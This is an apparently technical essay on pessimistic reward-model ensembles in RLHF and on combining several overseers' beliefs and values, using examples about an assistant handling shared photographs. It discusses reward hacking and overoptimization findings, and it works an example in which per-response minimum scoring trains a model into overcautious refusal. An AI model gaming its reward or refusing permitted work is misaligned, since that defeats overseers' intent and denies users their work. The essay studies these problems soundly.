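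In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the final score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the five scores produced similar gains, so pessimism wasn't responsible for all the improvement. But with noisy labels, averaging eventually led to overoptimization, in which quality falls as the reward model's score keeps rising. The two pessimistic methods avoided this.

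When Coste and colleagues instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. To eliminate it, they also had to add a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered significantly.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human preference data and built more varied ensembles by also repeating the reward models' pretraining, the expensive first stage of training, with different seeds. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, these ensembles beat the starting model 90% of the time according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. Both ensemble figures come from averaging the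 members' scores. They found that using the lowest score was "inferior to the alternatives" overall, although it was slightly ahead for smaller reward models on this task.

They also faced the problem of the arbitrary zero. Comparisons don't determine where each reward model's zero point lies, so the lowest of five scores is meaningless by itself. They therefore trained the models to keep the total score of each pair of responses near zero. This gives the models a common zero, but it is only a convention and doesn't indicate which responses people would find acceptable.

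### What pessimism costs

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (May 2025), Xu, Kang and colleagues measured the effect of combining two kinds of caution. They trained a reward model to predict people's recorded preferences while giving low scores, relative to a reference model, to the responses that a search for high rewards would find. They then trained language models with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, and used a separate language model to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

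| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | Win rate without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without either form of caution, the summaries were very poor. Either one alone raised the win rate to about 40%, but using both reduced it to 36.0%. The penalty excluded good summaries that were unlike the reference model's. Coste and colleagues had combined pessimism with a small penalty without a noticeable loss in performance, so the drop here probably depends on how strong each form of caution is.

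Theory suggests that pessimism should reduce performance little when the data cover the best responses. The guarantee in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* requires good data about the best responses, but not about all possible responses. Xu and colleagues' guarantee similarly compares their method only with policies that the data cover, and assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. Pessimism reduces performance most when the best response is unlike anything people have rated.

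Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution at one stage of training can make reward hacking worse at the next. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, keeping each closer to a reference model than the last, then trained each version further against the average score of three reward models. Their measure of reward-hacking damage rose with caution, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. This is weak evidence, since three unrelated results would come out in increasing order one time in six. They attribute the rise to caution making a model's responses less varied, but the three versions' responses were almost equally varied before the second stage. Caution in this experiment also means staying close to a reference model, which is different from planning for the worst value hypothesis.

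Other recent methods apply worst-case reasoning to different parts of training. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) fits the reward model to the worst distribution of preference data within a fixed distance of the real one. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses similar sets of distributions when updating the language model, and tests the method on mathematics and coding problems that differ from the training data. Both mainly protect against unfamiliar prompts and comparisons, so they deal with uncertainty about the world more than about values. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) is closer to using a set of value hypotheses, because it takes the lowest reward over an ensemble.

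### How closely an ensemble resembles a credal set

Five reward models can stand for five hypotheses about human values. Scoring a response by the lowest of their five scores gives the worst case over every possible weighting of the hypotheses. Coste and colleagues point out that this prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. It fails if all five share the same mistake.

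Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. About 8% of the responses in their data for a helpful assistant were lists. After training, this rose to roughly 50% with three of the five reward models and with the ensemble. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy shortened them and removed numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors. All the reward models gave higher scores to these changes, so taking the lowest score would probably not have prevented them.

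Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an averaged ensemble grows, the language model's performance approaches what it would be if trained on the reward models' shared average view. If that view is biased, the bias remains. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how many independent models an ensemble is worth. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

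J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more models with that correlation never raises this number above 2.

Disagreement among the models doesn't reveal a shared error either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by supposing that a response is worse than assumed and that every model overrates it by exactly that much more. The scores stay the same, so detecting the error requires some check on quality other than the scores.

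The scoring rules also differ from a lower expectation over policies. Suppose a language model gets two requests equally often and can refuse either, for a value of 0. One reward model rates answering the first request at −1 and answering the second at 3, and another swaps these ratings. Answering both is worth 1 on average under either reward model, so a maximin agent would answer both. But a developer who takes the lowest score for each response separately gets −1 both times and trains the model to refuse. The infra-Bayesian rule would avoid this overcaution because it takes the minimum of the whole policy's expected value across the reward models.

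The variance penalty is even further from a credal set. If two reward models rate a response 10 and 0, the average is 5 and the variance is 25. With a multiplier of 0.5, which worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests, the score is −7.5, lower than either model's rating. A second response rated 2 and 0 scores 0.5, which is higher, although neither model rates it above the first. This violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's monotonicity axiom, so no credal set could produce these scores. Hahami and colleagues show that the penalty matches the soft minimum exactly if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution and the multiplier is 1/(2β), but they add that the variance is hard to estimate from a few models. With five, the typical error is about 71%.

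Finally, a credal set over values should show how much people's values could differ, but members that differ only in their random seeds show how much training varies by chance. If annotators disagree because they want different things, every member learns a similar compromise between them. Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, which treats such disagreement as noise. These experiments are therefore useful evidence about errors in estimating one reward function, but very little evidence about what a maximin agent would do with a set of conflicting human values.

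## Combining overseers in classical imprecise probability

Annotators who disagree about a response may expect different consequences from it or want different things, and so may overseers, the people or bodies whose judgements an AI system should respect. The user with the photographs and the brother who shares the folder might disagree about whether a backup exists, which somebody can check. Or they might agree on every fact and still want different things done with the pictures. There are several reasonable ways to combine opinions about facts. When people differ in their values as well, the best-known results prove that no compromise has all the properties we would want.

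### Averaging opinions about facts

Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one belief. The linear pool is a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1:

p(E) = w₁p₁(E) + … + wₙpₙ(E).

A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of reactor accidents used it with equal weights. The geometric pool instead multiplies people's probabilities for each possible state ω, after raising each one to the power of that person's weight, and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

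p(ω) ∝ p₁(ω)^w₁ × … × pₙ(ω)^wₙ.

Suppose the user gives the backup a probability of 0.9 and the brother gives it 0.3. Then a message arrives saying "backup complete", and both siblings consider this message four times as likely if the backup exists as if it doesn't. With equal weights, the pools give these probabilities:

| | Linear | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.60 | 0.66 |
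| After it, if the siblings update and then pool | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| After it, if they pool and then update | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The linear pool depends on the order of pooling and updating, even though the siblings saw the same message and interpret it in the same way. The geometric pool avoids this, but it can raise the probability of an event above the figure both siblings gave it. Suppose both give the backup a probability of 0.5. If it is missing, either nobody set it up or somebody deleted it. The user gives these explanations probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the brother gives them 0.1 and 0.4. The geometric pool then gives the backup a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.56, only because the siblings disagree about why it might be missing.

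A multiplicative pool multiplies people's distributions without weights, along with a fixed starting distribution. It suits people who have separate evidence. If two people start at 0.5 and each reaches 0.8 independently, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, so the pool gives 0.94. If they both relied on the same evidence, the pool still gives 0.94, even though they agree on 0.8.

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana cite Robert Nau's observation that none of these pools passes all three tests. Adopting one overseer's opinion passes all three, but it isn't a compromise. Preserving independence is also a problem. Suppose the pooled probability of an event depends only on the overseers' probabilities for that event, and there are at least three mutually exclusive events. Then adopting one overseer's opinion is the only method that always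 keeps events independent when every overseer thinks they are.

It isn't obvious that a pool should pass all these tests. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, imagine asking two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. The first gives New Jersey 85%. The second gives it 90%, but is also certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A pool that uses only the answers about residence leaves out that belief, although it seems a good reason to discount the second professor.

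### Keeping every opinion

Levi had a more basic objection to averages. In 1985 he distinguished the consensus that people may reach by investigating a question from the common ground they need before they start. An average doesn't provide common ground, because it commits everyone to a number that perhaps nobody accepts and that no investigation supports. People who disagree about a plain fact can find common ground by suspending judgement on it. Levi's equivalent for probabilities is to treat everyone's distributions, and all mixtures of them, as still permissible.

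Stewart and Ojea Quintana turn this into a pooling method whose result is the convex hull of people's distributions. The siblings' pooled probability for the backup then ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. After the message it ranges from 0.63 to 0.97, whether they update before or after pooling. The hull passes all three tests that rule out the averages. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* shows that the order of pooling and updating also doesn't matter for some other kinds of updating. Ojea Quintana's *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities* applies Levi's idea to people who disagree even about which possibilities exist.

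The hull makes little use of private evidence. If only the user has seen the message, the pooled range becomes 0.3 to 0.97, because the brother still says 0.3. Stewart and Ojea Quintana think this is right, since the message isn't yet common ground. They think an outsider who treats the siblings' opinions as evidence should instead update on them, allowing for how well informed each sibling is. An AI system trying to find out whether the backup exists is in the outsider's position, and it should also read the message. The hull is more suitable when the system must act before anyone can settle the question and its overseers would object to it taking sides.

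### Union, intersection and weights

Overseers may have ranges instead of exact probabilities. Suppose the user thinks the probability of a backup is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the brother thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.4. The intersection of their ranges is empty, so it gives the assistant no belief to act on. The convex hull of the union runs from 0.2 to 0.9.

Nau objected to both methods because the union can only grow as more people join, and so reflects the least informative opinions, while the intersection can only shrink. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that the union grows, because a larger group usually has less common ground. They expect investigation, not pooling, to narrow the range.

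A nonempty intersection can still be misleading. If the brother's range were 0.2 to 0.6, the only probability in both ranges would be 0.6, so combining the views of two unsure people would produce an exact number. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) gives a similar example and describes the resulting confidence as poorly justified.

They also find the full hull too cautious, because it ignores how many people hold each opinion. If nine experts give an event a probability of 0.4 and one gives it 0.1, the hull runs from 0.1 to 0.4. It is the same if nine say 0.1 and one says 0.4. They propose choosing a set Λ of acceptable weightings of the experts and pooling the experts' sets C₁, …, Cₙ into

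C₀ = {λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ : λ in Λ, each pᵢ in Cᵢ}.

If the lone dissenter's weight can be anything from 0.05 to 0.2, the range is 0.34 to 0.385 in the first case and 0.115 to 0.16 in the second. If each sibling's weight can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, their original ranges pool to 0.36 to 0.70.

This pool is also easy to use with lower expectations. A bet that pays $100 if the backup exists has a lower expectation of $60 for the user and $20 for the brother. The lowest weighted average of these is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = $36, which equals the bet's lower expectation under the pooled set. The decision maker therefore needs only each expert's lower expectation for the bet, not their whole set of distributions.

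Crès and colleagues derive the rule from a strengthened unanimity condition. Under this condition, if every expert values one option at least as highly as the average of their values for two others, the decision maker must do so too. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (Hill, 2018) shows that ordinary unanimity is enough if the same rule has to work for every possible group of expert opinions and can use only the experts' valuations of the option being evaluated. Both results assume that the experts and the decision maker share a utility function.

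### What mixtures do to independence

Mixing overseers' opinions can destroy independence, as it did for the coins of bias 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose the folder has two copies, and both siblings believe the copies fail independently. The user gives each failure probability 0.2, and the brother gives each 0.8. In an even mixture, each failure has probability 0.5, but the loss of both copies has probability (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34 instead of the 0.25 that independence would require. The convex hull therefore contains distributions that contradict both siblings' belief in independence.

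Kyburg and Pittarelli argue that this can cost money. An agent thinks that the flips of a coin are independent and that its probability of heads, p, is between 0.1 and 0.5. An even mixture of the two extremes gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails a probability of 0.17. Using these odds, the agent pays $13 for a ticket worth $100 after two heads, and accepts $25.50 for a ticket that obliges it to pay $150 after heads then tails. The other party's expected profit is

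−250p² + 150p − 12.5,

which is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and positive everywhere in between, with a maximum of $10 at p = 0.3.

This objection is weaker than it looks. The agent breaks even under both distributions that went into the mixture and loses only if the bias is in between, which it accepted as possible but gave no weight. More generally, bets that are fair under a mixture can't lose on average under every distribution in it. If two overseers say 0.1 and 0.5 and there is no reason to consider other values, the objection doesn't apply.

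Stewart and Ojea Quintana add that the hull preserves a weaker kind of independence. The pooled probability that the first copy fails ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and this range stays the same after the siblings learn that the second has failed, even though individual mixtures change. The even mixture, for example, rises from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. An agent can instead skip the mixtures and keep only the opinions that people actually hold. This simpler pool passes the same tests as the hull and also preserves ordinary independence. *Set-based bayesianism* (1996) recommends sets that need not be convex, combined with E-admissibility. The choice between the two pools makes no difference to an agent that uses only lower expectations.

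### When overseers differ about both

The Pareto principle requires a group to prefer one option to another if all its members do. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that if the group and its members all maximise expected utility using the same probabilities, a version of this principle makes the group's utility function a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

This result fails when people have different probabilities. In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish considered two Bayesians with different probabilities and different utility functions who agree that some outcome is better than another. They assumed that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. Under these assumptions, the only expected-utility preferences that respect everything the two people agree on are each person's own.

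For example, the assistant could run an old clean-up program that will either delete the near-duplicates or restore pictures that somebody deleted years ago. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both siblings.

| | User | Brother | Even compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if it deletes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Value if it restores | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability that it deletes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected value of running it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

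Both siblings want to run the program, but the compromise is indifferent. Other compromises do no better. If a compromise gives deletion a probability of p, the user's values a weight of a and the brother's a weight of 1 − a, then running the program is worth (2a − 1)(2p − 1) under that compromise. Now suppose running it also causes a delay, which each sibling rates at −c. Both still want to run it whenever c is below 0.8. Running it has positive value under the compromise in all these cases only if (2a − 1)(2p − 1) is at least 0.8.

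The compromise's p also has to be between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, if the prizes were things both siblings like, the compromise would accept some bets on the program that both siblings would refuse. Within the range, the product reaches 0.8 only at a = 1 and p = 0.9, the user's values and beliefs, or at a = 0 and p = 0.1, the brother's.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) proves a related theorem for larger groups. It assumes that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, and that the members' probabilities or utility functions differ enough that none is a combination of the others. Under weak versions of the Pareto principle, one member then dictates the group's preferences in some respect. The strong version requires the group to prefer an option that is better for one member and no worse for anyone else. This rules out even dictatorship, because a dictator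 may be indifferent where somebody else isn't. Without the assumption about differences, other solutions sometimes exist. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* finds that even when values can depend on the state of the world, two Bayesians can compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

Seidenfeld and colleagues used their theorem to argue against convexity, because it implies that a mixture of two people's probabilities may not be an acceptable compromise between them. Levi replied by rejecting the Pareto principle. Mongin (2017) also thinks the principle is too broad, and calls agreement like the siblings' "spurious unanimity". At least one sibling is badly wrong about the program, and if they discussed it and came to share a belief, one of them would probably stop wanting to run it. An AI system that learned only that both siblings approve would not know that they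 disagree about what the program will do, so it should ask what they expect to happen as well as what they want done.

### Weaker kinds of agreement

One repair is to respect unanimous preferences only when people also agree about the relevant probabilities. In 2004 Gilboa, Dov Samet and Schmeidler showed that this allows a group to average its members' probabilities and utilities separately. But *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people sometimes agree on a probability only because they have different private information. Suppose a backup is usable exactly when the drive works and the password is right. The user knows that the drive works but gives the password a 0.5 probability of being right. The brother knows that the password is right but gives the drive a 0.5 probability of working. Both therefore assign a probability of 0.5 to the backup being usable, although their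 combined information shows that it is.

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, instead give each person a set of distributions and count a preference only if it holds under every distribution in that person's set. If the user thinks the probability that the clean-up program deletes is between 0.4 and 0.95, running it could be worth as little as −0.2 to the user, who therefore has no robust preference for it. The brother has no robust preference for running it either if his range is 0.05 to 0.6.

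A compromise is possible because these ranges overlap. Any robust preference that the siblings share holds for both of them at a probability of 0.5, so a group that uses 0.5 and any weighted sum of their utilities will respect it. The intersection is more useful here than it was for pooling facts because it keeps the group from overriding a robust agreement, though it may not be the group's best estimate. If the ranges don't overlap, the original problem can return.

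Danan and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker principle, which applies only to options whose outcomes everyone values alike. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) explains that a group following this principle must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a set of distributions that lies inside the convex hull of the union of its members' sets. This limits how wide the group's set can be but not how narrow. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) look for a limit on how narrow it can be by also respecting people who have reserved judgement. The full form of their principle usually makes one person's tastes decisive, because spurious unanimity can arise even among people with the same set of distributions. A weaker form works, and prevents the group from discarding any combination of distributions that its members find plausible.

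### Permissive rules for two siblings

Suppose now that the siblings agree on the facts. The user's values are v1, the brother's are v2, and w is the weight on v2. E-admissibility permits an option if it is best under at least one weighting in the set.

| | User (v1) | Brother (v2) | Best if w is | Permitted with all mixtures | Permitted with only v1 and v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete | 12 | −1 | at most 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
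| C: archive | 9 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.86 | Yes | No |
| B: sort | 3 | 3 | at least 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | never | No | No |

Archiving is both siblings' second choice, but without mixtures E-admissibility excludes it because neither sibling likes it best. Kyburg and Pittarelli treat admitting such an option as unnecessary indecision, since the hull permits three actions and the original opinions permit only two. Their complaint is fair when the opinions are about facts, because a mixture may be a belief that nobody holds and that the evidence rules out. But when people want different things, a mixture of their values is an ordinary compromise, so the case for including mixtures is stronger.

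Maximality permits A, B and C with or without the mixtures. But it can also permit a compromise that is worse for both people than a lottery over the other options. If archiving were worth only 5 to the user and 1.5 to the brother, deleting with probability 0.3 and sorting otherwise would be better for both on average, at 5.7 and 1.8. Maximality would still permit archiving if the lottery weren't an option, while E-admissibility would exclude it. Schervish and colleagues cite Walley's proof that the two rules agree for a closed convex set once every lottery is available.

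Neither rule needs a common scale if the set includes every weighting. Multiplying v2 by 4 moves the boundaries in the table from 0.5 and 0.86 to 0.2 and 0.6, but it doesn't change which options are best under some weighting. The scale does matter if somebody limits the weights.

These rules also give nobody a veto. If a third overseer wants the folder left alone and rates every action below shutdown, the rules permit shutdown as well as A, B and C, whereas the maximin rule would choose shutdown. But the permissive rules protect people less, because they allow the assistant to delete the near-duplicates, which the brother considers worse than doing nothing.

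### Choosing among permitted options

In 1986 the statisticians Christian Genest and James Zidek doubted whether anyone could use a set of probabilities "at the end of the day". The same doubt applies to a list of permitted actions, because the assistant still has to choose what to do. Eckersley suggests six options for a system in this position, but considers none of them ideal. The system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat all the permitted options as equally good, or do research to break the tie.

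Doing nothing is a poor default here, because both siblings prefer archiving or sorting to shutdown. Choosing at random isn't much better, because an even chance of A, B or C is worth 8 to the user and 1.33 to the brother, and archiving is worth more to both. If the set contains only v1 and v2, a fair coin toss between A and B is worth 7.5 to the user and 1 to the brother, so the assistant would be choosing at random between two permitted options when a forbidden one is better for both siblings.

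Asking is most useful when the overseers disagree about facts or haven't yet thought about the options. These siblings have already said what they want, so the assistant should ask whether they can agree on a compromise, and show each of them what the other would lose under each option. It can also look for new options, such as moving the near-duplicates to a disk the brother owns, which might satisfy them both.

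An agent that treats all permitted options as equally good can switch between them in a way that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose the assistant has sorted the pictures, which is worth 3 to each sibling. It switches to archiving, worth 9 to one and 2 to the other, and then back to sorting, which is now worth only 2.9 to each because the changes caused a small loss. Neither switch makes both siblings worse off, but together they leave both with less than they started with. The assistant can avoid this by remembering the options it gave up and refusing any later option that is worse for everyone than one of them. It should also be slower to choose permitted actions that it can't undo, such as deletion.

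If the siblings can't agree and the assistant has to act, it needs a second rule. Levi proposed choosing the E-admissible option with the best worst case. Under this rule, with all mixtures permitted, the assistant sorts if the values keep their original scale and archives if v2 is multiplied by 4. The choice of scale therefore matters again once the assistant has to pick one option.

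## Combining overseers in the infra-Bayesian framework

An infra-Bayesian agent gives every policy a score, so it doesn't need a second rule to choose between permitted options. But its designers must first decide how to combine what the overseers tell it.

### Mixture, union and intersection

Suppose the user is at least 60% sure that a backup of the photographs exists but knows nothing about its password. The brother is at least 70% sure that he has the right password but knows nothing about the backup. They can restore lost photographs only if the backup exists and the password is right. The table gives lower expectations for bets with a prize of $100.

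| The bet pays if | User | Brother | Equal mixture | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup exists | $60 | $0 | $30 | $0 | $60 |
| The password is right | $0 | $70 | $35 | $0 | $70 |
| Both | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $30 |

The mixture averages the siblings' lower expectations, which suits a designer who can say how much to trust each sibling. If the designer can't say, the union is more suitable, and it takes the smaller of the two lower expectations. The intersection assumes that each sibling's belief is correct, though possibly incomplete. Only the intersection gives the last bet any value, because two events with probabilities of at least 0.6 and 0.7 must occur together with a probability of at least 0.3.

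The same operations work on values. Suppose three overseers agree on the facts, but two hold v1 and one holds v2.

| | Each v1 overseer | v2 overseer | Average | Lowest value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete | 12 | −1 | 7.67 | −1 | Excluded |
| C: archive | 9 | 2 | 6.67 | 2 | 162 |
| B: sort | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equally weighted mixture and the intersection pick A, and the union picks B. In this theory, a set of utility functions includes every function at least as high as one already in it, since adding these can't lower the minimum. The intersection therefore contains only functions at least as high as both v1 and v2, so it scores each option by the overseer who rates it highest. Scoring options this way makes sense if each overseer has noticed benefits that the others missed, but not if they want different things.

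Designers can also put Knightian uncertainty on the weights. If each overseer's weight can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, the lowest weighted averages are 4.2 for A, 3 for B and 4.8 for C, so the agent picks C.

### Nash bargaining as a worst case

The last column of the table uses Nash bargaining, which multiplies the overseers' gains over a disagreement point, the outcome if they can't agree. Here that outcome is shutdown. C scores 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 and B scores 27, while A is excluded because the v2 overseer would prefer shutdown. C also beats every lottery over the options. Multiplying v2 by 4 multiplies every product by 4 without changing the ranking, so the overseers don't need a common unit.

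Kosoy wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that Nash bargaining can be regarded as a special case of infra-Bayesianism, and promised an article by Appel explaining this. The connection seems surprising because Nash bargaining maximizes a product rather than a minimum. Appel's article, *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, explains it with a theorem about ways of scoring lotteries. If the score of a mixture of lotteries is never lower than the same mixture of their scores, and a mild continuity condition holds, then the score is the lowest expected value over some set of utility functions. Appel calls such a score an infrafunction. The geometric mean of the overseers' expected utilities (here the cube root of their product) meets these conditions, so it must be the lowest expected value over some set of utility functions, though Appel didn't know which ones.

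For a finite number of overseers, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means supplies an answer. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the overseers' values for an option, its score is

min over λ₁λ₂λ₃ = 1 of (λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃)/3,

where the λs are positive. An imaginary opponent rescales each overseer's utility function, and the agent then takes the average. For C, the worst multipliers are about 0.61 for each v1 overseer and 2.73 for the v2 overseer. They make all three values 5.45, which is the cube root of 162. For B, the values are already equal, so the opponent can't do better than leave them alone. For A, the opponent can multiply the −1 by as large a number as it likes, so A has no lowest score. Nash bargaining is therefore what a maximin agent does if it has Knightian uncertainty about how the overseers' units compare.

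Appel also shows that averaging, Nash bargaining and maximin belong to one family. If overseer i has weight wᵢ and no value is negative, the family's scores are

(Σ wᵢuᵢ^p)^(1/p).

This is the average at p = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p approaches −∞. With equal weights, C ranks above B unless p is below about −2.6.

Commenting on the article, Garrabrant instead valued the construction because its results can be combined again. The usual Nash solution gives only the best option, whereas an infrafunction scores every lottery, so designers could merge the views within each household and then merge the households' infrafunctions. Garrabrant also liked that the construction resists "utility monsters", whose stakes are so large that they dominate any average.

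### Bargaining between possible users

Kosoy's plan for an AI that learns one user's values ends with an optional step in which the possible users bargain with each other. The disagreement point is the policy with the highest average utility across hypotheses about the user. Each possible user judges results by their own inferred prior and utility function.

This starting point can make the bargain pointless. If the user holds v1 with probability 2/3 and v2 with probability 1/3, A has the highest weighted average. The v1 user would lose 3 by moving from A to C and 9 by moving to B, so the bargain stays at A. If it had started from shutdown, the same two users, weighted by their probabilities, would have settled on C. In general, no policy is better for every user than the one with the highest weighted average, as long as the users judge results by the same method used to compute the average.

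One of Kosoy's possible users may think that another hypothesis could be true, and care about what the AI does in that case. The average ignores this concern because, under each hypothesis, it counts only that hypothesis's own user. Bargaining lets the users make concessions to each other across hypotheses. Kosoy calls this acausal trade because the parties never interact.

The plan doesn't yet cover more than one actual user. Kosoy leaves that as an exercise, and speculates that the AI might arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation. In a related proposal, agents run the same program in different roles, and their best shared policy maximises the average of the roles' utilities, weighted by each role's prior probability. No observation can reveal those probabilities, so Kosoy describes the prior as defining a "notion of fairness". If the three overseers' positions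 were equally likely roles, this policy would delete the pictures.

Hanna Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), based on an idea of Kosoy's, studies agents that play the same game repeatedly. Each agent acts on its most promising hypothesis about the others until events contradict it, so its demands fall until they are compatible with everyone else's. Gabor argues informally that two such agents will usually reach an outcome with no alternative that is better for both. With three agents, two can lock in a deal that excludes the third, as in a game where each player names a partner and only two who name each other share the prize. Kosoy considers this research relevant to bargaining between possible users and to serving several real ones, but wrote in a review that "the jury is still very much out".

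### Vetoes, numbers and exaggeration

Maximin gives a veto to a fourth overseer who rates every action −1, just as it did to the hypothesis that nobody should touch the folder. Nash bargaining has the same problem, because no action is then better than shutdown for every overseer. Limiting the weights removes the veto. If each of the four weights is between 0.1 and 0.4, the lowest weighted averages are 1.6 for A, 1.4 for B and 2.2 for C, so the assistant archives.

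Maximin also ignores how many overseers hold each view. With 99 overseers who hold v1 and one who holds v2, it still picks B over C, which leaves the 99 worse off by 6 each and the one better off by 1. Nash bargaining does take these numbers into account. Its best plan in this case is a lottery with a 63% chance of A and a 37% chance of C. The lottery is worth 0.11 to the v2 overseer, which is barely better than shutdown, and the pictures will probably be deleted.

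The usual defence of maximin is that it protects minorities. Averaging lets two overseers delete pictures that the third wants to keep, and they could do this every time. Being outnumbered doesn't make the third overseer's loss smaller. This is a good argument against A, but a weaker one for choosing B over C, since the v2 overseer already prefers C to shutdown. A rule that excluded any option worse than shutdown for some overseer, and then averaged over the overseers, would choose C.

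Even the protection against A can fail when the agent plans for several possible situations. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the assistant tidies the folder or prints a photo book, which is worth 3 under v1 and 15 under v2. If the coin selects the folder, Appel's update for infrafunctions, like the one for beliefs, still counts the value of the excluded branch. A is now worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 under v1 and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 15 = 7 under v2. Its lowest value is 7, compared with 6 for C and 3 for B, so an agent choosing a single option deletes the pictures. The update keeps the agent consistent with its original plan, but the v2 overseer could reasonably complain that its interests count for less because of a book the assistant never printed.

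A more practical problem is that overseers can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one of the two v1 overseers falsely rates sorting at 1 instead of 3. The lowest values are then 1 for sorting and 2 for archiving, so the maximin agent archives and the liar gets 9 instead of 3. If the v2 overseer retaliates by rating archiving below shutdown, and the liar then does the same to sorting, the assistant shuts down. Everyone gets 0, although sorting would have been worth 3 to each of them.

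Overseers can also gain by lying under other rules. Under averaging, the v2 overseer can get C instead of A by rating A below −4. With 99 v1 overseers, the false rating would have to be below −295, whereas under maximin the size of the lie needed does not depend on the number of overseers. Under Nash bargaining, rescaling a whole utility function does not change the outcome, but if the assistant can choose only single options, the v2 overseer can get B by falsely rating C at 0.3.

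*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies this problem for people who compare a model's outputs. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off person, isn't strategyproof, and neither is a method that maximises a pessimistic estimate of average welfare. In the paper's worst case for the second method, one person overstates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about, and average welfare falls almost to zero.

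They also prove that, with k people, any strategyproof method can end up with no more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare, however much data it has. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed outcomes. The risk of exaggeration is therefore a weak reason to reject maximin in favour of another rule, unless that rule makes lying much harder.

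Their own method is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions, including that policies can vary each relevant feature independently. It takes the median of people's estimated feature weights, then plans for the worst case over the remaining statistical uncertainty. It therefore applies pessimism to noise in the data but not to disagreement between people. In the photograph example, the median ratings are 12 for A, 9 for C and 3 for B. The v2 overseer couldn't change the choice of A even by rating it −1,000, so using the median limits the effect of a minority's honest complaint as well as that of exaggeration.

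### Unanimous preferences

If everyone prefers one option to another, that option also has the higher average and the higher minimum. This holds even when the overseers disagree about facts, provided that the agent keeps each person's beliefs and values together. Both siblings expected a gain of 0.8 from running the old clean-up program, which would either delete or restore pictures. The lower expectation over their two belief–value pairs is therefore 0.8, and the assistant runs the program. The impossibility results for compromises don't apply, because a maximin agent doesn't maximise expected utility. But the siblings' agreement rests on opposite predictions. If the assistant instead combines every belief with every set of values, the user's values and the brother's prediction give −0.8, and it doesn't run the program.

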